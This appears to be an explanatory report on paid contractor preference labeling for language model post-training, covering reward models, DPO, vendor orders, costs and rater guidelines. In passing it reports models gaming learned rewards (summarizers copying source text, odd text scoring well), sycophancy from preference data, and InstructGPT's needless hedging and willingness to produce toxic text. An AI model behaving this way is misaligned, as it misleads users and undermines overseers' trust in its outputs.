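# Paid contractor preference labeling for language model post-training

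## What a preference label is and how it trains a model

In preference labeling, a person compares two or more responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt and records which one they think is better. Each recorded judgment is called a preference label. AI developers pay contractors to produce these labels in bulk, then train their models on them. This is part of post-training, which takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it to be useful and well behaved. A contractor who makes these judgments is called a rater in this report, and a labeler, annotator or crowdworker in some research papers. The guidelines are the written instructions that define "better" for the rater. A vendor is a company, such as Scale AI, that recruits and manages raters and sells their labels.

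The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026) illustrates the effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model trained only to predict text names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and stray facts about the calendar. A post-trained model stops after a two-sentence answer.

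Developers ask people which answer is better because nobody has managed to write a formula that decides this. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward, and hand-written rewards have a poor record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, or piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring the objective from comparisons between behaviors instead. As Lambert points out, it is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

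### From a rater's choice to a score

In an example prompt from Lambert, a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. A blunt response tells the user to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warm response acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and picking the one or two points that matter most. If a rater picks the warm response, the developer needs to keep only the prompt, the two responses and a mark for the winner for training, not the rater's reasons. The mark shows only that the rater preferred one response to the other, and both could be wrong.

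Many labeling interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Training then used only which response the rater preferred, so a slight preference had the same effect as a strong one.

The classic example is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then compared responses to 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers trying out OpenAI's models and 6,623 from the contractors themselves. The last step used 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels.

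For each prompt in the comparison step, a rater scored every response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice or made things up), and then ranked all the responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt, with 4 to 9 responses, yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Across 33,207 prompts, that comes to roughly 199,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the interface encouraged when two responses seemed about equally good.

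Counting those pairs overstates how much human judgment the dataset contains. The 36 comparisons from a single ranking of nine texts reflect one person's judgment and overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of its performance on new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together. The number of rankings is therefore a better measure of such a dataset's size than the number of pairs.

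A reward model learns from preference labels to score responses as raters would. OpenAI built the one for InstructGPT by removing a language model's final layer, which produces the next word, and having the network output a single number instead. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion. OpenAI used the smaller size partly to save computing power and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

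### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

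The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted share of choices that go to A is 50% when the two scores are equal and 73% when A's score is higher by 1. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is chosen, so a 60% preference for A, or odds of 1.5 to 1, corresponds to a difference of about 0.41.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share choosing A | Push from one label that favors A |
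|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |

The last column shows how a label trains the reward model. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over the pairs, so each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite label. If the warm and blunt responses start with equal scores, the rater's label pushes them apart with a strength of 0.50. Once the winner leads by 1, the same label pushes with a strength of only 0.27.

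Suppose that out of 100 labels on pairs like this one, 73 favor the warm response and 27 the blunt one. The 73 pushes of 0.27 in one direction balance the 27 pushes of 0.73 in the other, and the gap settles at 1. The size of the gap therefore reflects how much raters disagree. In InstructGPT, most comparisons had only one rater because of cost, so nobody observed a split like this for most pairs. The reward model had to infer such splits from how raters chose on similar pairs.

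The formula does not distinguish between weak preferences and disagreement. A gap of 0.41 can mean that everyone finds the two responses almost equally good, or that six in ten people strongly prefer one and four in ten just as strongly prefer the other. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that when raters disagree, training toward the average may be the wrong aim, and that for text that mostly affects a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

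The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the scores of both responses to a prompt leaves every prediction the same, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another, because no rater compared the two. OpenAI set its zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

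To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained the models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices in the unseen group, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. Random guessing would get about 50%, and the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

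### Training the language model on the scores

In the final step, the rater's choice on the panicking presenter affects the language model only indirectly. The language model writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). If the reward model has learned from many labels that raters like a word of sympathy before advice, the language model will tend to offer sympathy first, even on prompts no rater has seen.

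Left alone, it would drift too far. The reward model is only reliable on text resembling the responses that raters compared, and a language model trained hard against it will find odd text that scores well for no good reason. So the quantity that training maximizes includes a penalty:

score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The setting β controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. A response that has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was before receives a penalty of β points, so it needs at least that much extra score to be worthwhile.

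Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. But the model also picked up unintended habits. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because their instructions told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

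Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's responses. Lambert considers labels most useful when the responses come from the current family of models, since each model has its own writing patterns and mistakes. Preference labels, unlike a list of correct answers, therefore become less useful as models change.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, depends on raters' labels as much as reinforcement learning does, but needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a formula for the language model that is best under the penalized objective above, given any reward. They rearranged it to give the reward that a language model implies. The implied score of a response is β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends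 only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that a rater prefers A to B can then be calculated from probabilities that the language model already produces. For example, if β is 0.1 and the two responses' logarithms differ by 10, their scores differ by 1, which predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response. Training on each label raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the adjustment is largest when the model has the order wrong. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

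### Developer, vendor, rater and user

Four parties have a hand in all this, and they see rather little of one another.

The developer chooses the prompts, writes the guidelines and trains the model. OpenAI worked unusually closely with its raters for InstructGPT. It hired about 40 of them through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, kept the team small to make communication easier, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues still got much of their information about who the raters were from a voluntary, anonymous survey with 19 respondents.

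A vendor knows its workforce and the labeling guidelines, which it settles with the developer at the start of a contract, but only the developer can measure whether the labels improve the model. Lambert warns that a developer without its training pipeline ready will be slow to give the vendor the information it wants for improving the work during collection.

The rater sees the prompt, the responses and the guidelines, but not the person who wrote the prompt or the situation in which that person will read the answer. OpenAI's raters had to guess at the user's intent and skip prompts where it was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's interpretation could differ from what the user meant.

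The user gets the finished model. People who tried early versions of InstructGPT in OpenAI's web interface also saw a notice that OpenAI might use their prompts as training data. "The user" can mean two parties, because OpenAI's customers were often building products for other people. A customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

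A label never reflects only one person's taste. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to their raters' preferences and also to their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, and that the raters made their judgments as part of a paid job.

### Where human labels stand in 2026

When developers first trained models this way, paying people was the only practical source of preference labels. It now competes with three others.

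The closest substitute for human labels is AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better response. The approach got its name from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where the judging model receives a written principle with each pair. These labels go into the same Bradley-Terry formula as human labels. According to Lambert, a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost from $100,000 to over $1 million from people and less than $1,000 from a model.

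Verifiable rewards require no comparison between responses, because a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. This method was central to the reasoning models of 2025. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, went through large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before reward models for general preferences were added in the last stage, alongside more reasoning problems. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, a developer may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and has to decide by how much.

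Rubrics extend checking to prompts with no single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one prompt. One of Lambert's examples is for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It includes hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles (language that stimulates curiosity). An AI judge assesses the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward, so the reward is only as reliable as the judge.

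This method still uses preference labels, but at an earlier stage. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a rubric and another uses it to judge two responses. Both models learn from whether the verdict matches a preference label. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests rubrics on long research reports. General rubrics written by people identified the report humans preferred at close to chance level. Rubrics that a model generated for each prompt did substantially better, and the best of them came from a model trained mainly on agreement with human preferences.

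Among developers that publish technical reports, Nvidia is the clearest case of one that still uses preference labels made by people. According to Lambert, its Nemotron models use human labels from Scale AI mixed with AI feedback, and Nvidia has released the largest recent sets of human preference data, under the name HelpSteer. He also cites reports that Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 used DPO, and that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 each began as a set of specialist models, which the developers then merged into one. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and the other two had more than ten each. None of this shows what share of the preference labels behind current models came from people. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

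OpenAI and Anthropic have not published full training details for their closed models, ChatGPT and Claude. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, so any percentage given for it is a guess.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, while the large laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The early studies mostly tested chat, and some later ones that covered a wider range of tasks got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. The laboratories' spending shows only that they believe the labels are valuable. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have a lot. This understates the bias in human labels, since the same book warns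 of preference data that favors long answers, flattery and a strong opening. It is more defensible to say that a single AI judge repeats its errors across the whole dataset, whereas the quirks of many raters partly cancel out. The errors that raters share do not cancel out, so the reward model learns them.

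## Ordering labels from a vendor

Developers can recruit their own raters, but most pay a vendor to do it. Good raters are in short supply, and Lambert says access to them depends on personal connections. Vendors prioritize customers with large budgets and famous names, and they often discount the first batches to win a customer. A company new to the market may struggle to get labels quickly. Much of the public detail about these contracts comes from Lambert, who recalls in *Lecture 8*, a talk from his 2026 course, that he commissioned a dataset at Hugging Face in the same way as the large laboratories. His account reflects one buyer's view, and the market changes fast.

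### From specification to delivery

A developer who wants 100,000 comparisons of chatbot answers first settles a contract with a vendor. The contract needs careful reading, because a vendor's default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data publicly. The developer and vendor then agree on the guidelines, which are long documents covering priorities and corner cases.

Guidelines never cover every case, so the developer can add comparisons that its own staff have labeled. These examples show raters how the developer decides close calls. OpenAI supplied about 100 of them with its instructions for an early order from Scale AI (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The vendor can also use such examples to check whether its raters have understood. In a blog post about the same order, Scale AI describes giving its workers a small daily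 sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labeled, with an automatic alert if quality dropped.

The vendor then has to find raters. A developer must book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead, and it can't always postpone if its model is not ready. Lambert compares how vendors plan their workforces to how AI laboratories schedule large jobs on their computing clusters.

In his example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, labels arrive in weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks serve as a pilot, during which the developer reads the labels and corrects raters' misunderstandings of the guidelines. It should expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. The vendor may also start cautiously. For OpenAI's order, Scale first routed tasks to its most trusted raters, and opened the project to its wider workforce only when it had enough hidden test tasks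 to check the additional raters' work.

Vendors normally review labels before delivering them. On most projects, this process took Scale days. It sent each task through several people, either one after another or in parallel, then held the finished batch while it gathered more evidence of each rater's reliability and relabeled the tasks it had doubts about.

When a batch arrives, the developer accepts it or sends it back. Preference labels can't be checked against a correct answer, so the most telling test is whether training on the batch improves the model. Lambert's target is a visible improvement by the fourth or fifth week, which requires the developer to have its training and evaluation systems running before the first delivery. A first-time team may reach the last weeks without any clear gain, while raters are still comparing responses from a model the team has little confidence in.

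Lambert also reports repeated cases of vendors failing to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A developer is in a stronger position if the contract specifies what makes a label unusable, how long the developer has to reject a batch and who pays for the rework.

### Where the prompts and responses come from

Every comparison needs a prompt, and the developer has to decide where to get it. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which kept the data close to real use, but raters had to guess what the customer had meant. For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, raters wrote their own prompts and then judged the answers. They knew what they had wanted, but users may want different things. OpenAI's 2019 order used existing text, such as passages from books, news articles and Reddit posts.

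Raters who write their own prompts may also favor answers that agree with them, which would train the model toward sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Lambert credits this concern to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Having someone else compare the answers would avoid the problem, but it makes long conversations impractical, since the person who wrote the first message has to be there to write the next one. Live conversations also require the developer to keep its models running whenever raters are working.

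The responses that raters compare should come from a recent version of the model being trained. Suppose the first version rambles, and raters consistently choose the shorter answer. The reward model learns to penalize rambling, and training on its scores produces a second version that is concise but sometimes leaves out a necessary warning. None of the old comparisons involved that fault, so the reward model may score the new answers highly. To correct the reward model, the developer needs raters to compare answers from the second version.

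Example answers written by people don't go out of date in this way, because the model learns to imitate them and its own responses aren't used. A developer can therefore buy them with much less time pressure. For preference labels, the developer has to coordinate the vendor's schedule with its own training runs, and OpenAI and Meta did this very differently.

### OpenAI's order of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model, to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Their training program sent requests directly to Scale's workforce. Each request contained a text and four possible continuations or summaries, and the rater replied with the number of the one they preferred. Offering four options made better use of the time a rater spent reading the text.

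The style tasks needed about 5,000 labels, and the summarization tasks needed 60,000. OpenAI wanted each label back within 30 minutes, at a rate of about 5,000 an hour. At that rate, Scale's workforce could have produced all 60,000 in 12 hours, but an experiment ran over several days because the model had to train between requests.

The program calculated how many labels it needed at each point in training:

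labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training began, N is the total number ordered, and t is the fraction of training completed. Halfway through, t is 0.5 and the last bracket equals 0.75, so three-quarters of the remaining labels had to be collected by then. If labels fell behind this schedule, training paused. The program also kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters and retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

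This left no time for Scale's usual review. One person labeled each task, and Scale sent the answer straight back to OpenAI. Scale could identify careless raters with hidden test tasks, but by then OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on some of those raters' labels. Waiting for OpenAI was also a problem for Scale, which at one point gave its raters tasks from a copy of an old project to keep them in practice until more work arrived.

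The summarizing model learned mostly to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. OpenAI had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some raters were just checking for copied text, which is quick, and admitted that they had missed this because continuous data collection made quality control harder.

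Fresh responses helped on only some of the tasks. For the style tasks, models trained on continuously collected labels did no better than models trained on labels for the original GPT-2's text. For summaries, raters preferred the continuously trained model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). These results only weakly support a general rule, because they varied considerably between training runs and the judges came from the same workforce that had labeled the training data. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that future orders should come in batches: collect labels, train the reward model, train the language model against it, then collect labels on the new model's responses. Each batch could then take longer, leaving time to check it.

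### Llama 2's weekly batches

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's order for the model produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For each one, a rater wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different variants of the model, and recorded how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

| Batch | Comparisons | Average length of an example, in tokens |
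|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |

Meta's last batch was about 45 times the size of its first, and the final three made up 45% of the total. Meta said the batches grew because new raters joined and existing ones got faster. Starting small also suits a buyer that expects its early labels to be the worst, because it spends most of its money on labels from raters who have had time to learn the task.

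A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the language model's answers change, so Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the language model before each new round of training. It set aside 1,000 examples from every batch to test the reward models. It asked raters to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones.

As the model improved, the answers became harder to compare, and the share of pairs that raters marked as nearly equal rose sharply. These labels are difficult to learn from. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when the two were almost equal. A late batch could therefore contain many more labels than an early one without improving the reward model proportionately. Even so, accuracy was still rising with more data when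 collection ended, so Meta had a reason to keep buying labels.

While collecting example answers for Llama 2, Meta found that using different vendors and platforms could lead to markedly different model performance.

Meta kept the method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference labels on responses from the latest models. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on every label it had collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

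### What an order costs

A hypothetical order of 100,000 comparisons would take 10,000 hours if each comparison took 6 minutes. At $30 an hour, raters would earn $300,000, or $3 per comparison. To finish in six weeks, the vendor would need about 83 people working 20 hours a week.

The developer pays the vendor's share on top of the contractors' pay. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article, relays a report by the technology news site The Information that Mercor, a vendor that specializes in expert work, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If the vendor in this example pays out the same fraction, the developer pays $450,000, or $4.50 per comparison.

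Ziegler and colleagues measured how often raters agreed by having five different raters answer 5% of their requests. Doing the same here would add 20,000 repeat labels. The table shows how this and other choices change the bill, assuming throughout that two-thirds of the price goes to raters.

| Order of 100,000 comparisons | Hours | Raters' pay | Price to developer | Price per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
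| 6 minutes each, $30 an hour | 10,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 | $4.50 |
| Same, but 2 minutes each | 3,333 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $1.50 |
| Same, with 5% labeled five times | 12,000 | $360,000 | $540,000 | $5.40 |
| Same, with all labeled three times | 30,000 | $900,000 | $1,350,000 | $13.50 |
| 6 minutes each, experts at $100 an hour | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $15.00 |

Discarding labels further raises the price per usable comparison. If the developer pays $540,000 for 100,000 comparisons and rejects a fifth of them, each of the remaining 80,000 has cost $6.75.

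These results are in line with Lambert's prices of $1 to over $10. His example contract of about $500,000 would buy around 111,000 comparisons at $4.50 each. The Llama 2 order would have cost about $6.4 million at the same price, but this is only a rough figure because it assumes 6 minutes per comparison and the same pay. These sums exclude the developer's own staff and computing, as well as labels that never reach a finished model. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on such unused labels.

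### The suppliers in late 2026

Scale AI was long the best-known vendor, but its position changed in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) describes the stake as non-voting and gives the resulting $29 billion as Scale's latest confirmed valuation. Scale's other customers now had a supplier almost half owned by a competitor. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Google were leaving, though OpenAI denied that fear for its trade secrets was the reason. Scale laid off 14% of its staff within about a month of the deal.

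Scale AI's revenue figures come from news reports and projections. Mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים* relays Bloomberg's figure of about $870 million for 2024 and the company's expectation, from before the Meta deal, of $2 billion for 2025. For 2026, Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a Forbes projection of just over $1 billion and links the growth to contracts with large companies and government agencies. The same article reports dozens of job cuts in the team that supplies data to AI developers. Scale is still in that business, and its announcement of a new chief executive names software applications and data for AI models as its two core businesses (Scale AI, 2026). Because total revenue covers both, it is a poor guide to how many labels Scale sells.

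Mercor started as a hiring platform and now recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to train and test models. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that the company raised $750 million in November, at twice its valuation a year earlier. According to the financial document behind The Information's report, Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% from companies that develop AI models, and had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June.

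Mercor's daily payments to contractors offer one check on that rate. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an article from The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If that is two-thirds of revenue, revenue is about $2.2 billion. The figures are consistent, but they all originate with Mercor. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two people who know of the plan, that the company hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers.

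Surge AI is known for preference labels from skilled raters. It is the hardest of the three vendors to measure because it has never raised outside capital and discloses little. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and attributes the figure to Surge. Contrary Research also claims that Surge charges from 50% more to ten times as much as its competitors, but Surge publishes no prices to confirm this. The same profile lists Handshake, Turing and micro1 as rivals that also recruit experts for AI developers.

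These figures all combine preference labels with everything else the vendors sell. Surge and Mercor have both moved into reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where an AI system practices tasks and a program scores the result. A vendor's revenue can grow quickly while its sales of preference labels shrink.

### What secrecy does to the work

Developers protect their preference data with confidentiality agreements, and the companies involved normally keep the guidelines private. According to Contrary Research, Surge recruits raters through a subsidiary called Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge. A rater who signs up there may not know which vendor they are working for, let alone which developer ordered the work or who will use the model.

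When two answers suit different people, a rater who doesn't know the audience has to guess which is better, unless the guidelines settle it. A short answer full of technical terms, for example, might suit an engineer and baffle a schoolchild. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT could ask the researchers about such cases in a shared chat room. On a secret project, a question may have to go through the vendor, and the rater may have finished the task before an answer comes back.

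Secrecy also makes it harder for the vendor to improve. A vendor can correct its raters sooner if it knows which labels helped the model, but those results reveal what the developer is working on and how well that work is going. The developer has more reason to withhold them when the vendor also works for its competitors.

Sharing a vendor also carries a risk of leaks. Jackson reports that in June 2025 Scale left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach at the vendor in March 2026, and had not resumed it as of July. A developer that suspended work partway through a six-week order could have to start again with new raters while its model continued to change.

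Buyers have trouble checking a vendor's record because confidential clients can't easily serve as references, and Lambert mentions vendors that advertised customers they had never worked with. Without the guidelines and the labels, outside researchers can't tell whether a model's odd habit came from the developer's instructions, from raters who ignored them, or from a later stage of training.

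## Writing the rater guidelines

A developer writing guidelines has to decide what "better" means, which criterion takes priority when two conflict, what each point on the answer scale means, how raters should handle ties, and when they may skip a task. If the guidelines leave something out, each rater will decide it in their own way.

A basic set of guidelines fits on a page or two. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) asked raters to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers and defined helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters moved a slider from 1 (answer A is much better) to 8 (answer B is much better). The scale had no midpoint, so a rater who thought the answers equally good still had to pick 4, a slight preference for A, or 5, a slight preference for B. A rater who had never heard of Harry Potter could do some light research or skip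 the task if asked to judge a conversation between him and Hermione. Lambert also listed faults to watch for, such as promising to do the task and then not doing it.

These instructions set no order of priorities, so a rater who finds a confident wrong answer more useful than a cautious right one can choose it without breaking any rule. Forcing a choice can also bias the labels. If raters pick 4 or 5 at random when they see no difference, their choices roughly cancel out over many pairs. But if most of them favor the longer answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Allowing ties avoids this, though it also lets a hurried rater mark a tie without comparing the answers carefully. Letting raters skip pairs keeps uninformed guesses out of the data, but it leaves the reward model with few labels on the subjects raters find hardest.

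### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters much more guidance. The excerpt of the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published comes from the final evaluation, in which raters compared the models' answers. OpenAI revised the instructions throughout the project, so the raters who labeled the training data did not use exactly this text.

The rater first had to work out what the user wanted. Some prompts were plain instructions, such as a request for a story about a wise frog. Others only implied the task. For example, a user might type several film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabeled one. The rater then judged the answers on three criteria.

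| Criterion | What OpenAI meant by it | Some of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Answers the question the user meant to ask; doesn't assume that "football" is the American game; doesn't ramble |
| Truthful | Gives accurate information and doesn't mislead | Adds nothing to a summary that isn't in the source; corrects a false premise |
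| Harmless | Causes no physical, psychological or social harm, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions | Treats people with respect; gives no bad real-world advice; includes violence only if the user asked for it |

Some of the examples involve fine distinctions. If a user pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, the reply shouldn't say that the user is busy this week but free next weekend, because the model can't know that. If the user asks for an email to Socrates, the model can make up any details.

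The three criteria often conflict, so OpenAI added a rule for trading them off. By default, raters were to rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. They could rank the more helpful answer higher only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

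Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan for Lisbon. One answer is a detailed itinerary that gets a museum's opening time wrong by half an hour, and the other is accurate but only names three sights. The rater should prefer the itinerary because it meets all three conditions. If the user instead asks how much medicine to give a child, and the more detailed answer gets the dose slightly wrong, the rater should prefer the accurate answer, however little detail it gives.

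Sometimes two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, say one with a false claim and the other with an insult. OpenAI told raters to give the lower ranking to the answer more likely to harm the end user, and to mark a tie if the task didn't make clear which answer that was. In other borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

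Two careful raters can still disagree when applying this rule, because "much more helpful" and "slightly less truthful" have no exact definition. But the rule limits their disagreement to questions of degree, whereas raters working from Lambert's page could weigh truthfulness against helpfulness however they liked.

OpenAI also learned to avoid questions that raters couldn't answer. Early in the project, it asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but it dropped this question because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use the text. An abusive paragraph, for example, is harmful in a customer service chat but useful to an engineer building a filter for abuse. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that raters could answer from the text itself, including whether it denigrated a protected group and whether it contained sexual or violent content.

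Even careful instructions can contain mistakes. For a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI asked raters to score how plausibly an answer continued a sentence. The introduction to the instructions gave the scale as 0 to 2, and the definition gave it as 1 to 7. In a later example, a score of 2 meant plausible, though it would be close to the worst score on the seven-point scale. The inconsistency looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and this kind of error should turn up in a pilot batch.

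### What the instructions did to the model

OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels. If a user asked for help writing a threatening letter, a rater labeling training data would choose the well-written threat, while a rater in the final evaluation would choose a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues write that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. They put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model when to refuse raised problems they left for later work. Products carry different risks, so customers would probably need to adjust what the model refuses. A model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

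The finished model behaved much as expected from this order. It followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when researchers told it to be toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3. OpenAI didn't train a second model on labels with the opposite priorities, so it is unclear how much of this behavior came from the guidelines. Raters in the final evaluation still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, probably because most prompts didn't require choosing between helping and avoiding harm. Only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content.

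Excessive hedging, as in InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin, is the clearest suspected case of rater guidelines affecting a model's behavior. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility was the cause. A rater can reward "it's hard to say" only when the answer really is uncertain, but a reward model can detect the phrase much more easily than the uncertainty, so the language model may learn to use the phrase everywhere.

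Ouyang and colleagues base this suspicion on a pattern in the answers, not an experiment. To test it, a developer would have to collect labels on the same answers under instructions with and without the line about humility, then train a model on each set of labels. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect labels and models.

Raters also need to see enough prompts that a rule applies to, or they can't teach the model to follow it. Under the evaluation instructions, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than reply that it's "not totally clear". InstructGPT made a very similar mistake. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of prompts with false premises in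 the training data.

### Whose judgment a label records

In 2022, Anthropic took a very different approach and mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", according to a passage by its researchers quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). The researchers wanted to test training methods, not to define the two words. They also hoped that a varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as valuable as a smaller dataset with more checking.

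Coyne, a philosopher, argues that the choice between Anthropic's rougher-looking instructions and OpenAI's depends on what a developer wants raters' judgments for. He distinguishes three roles for those judgments.

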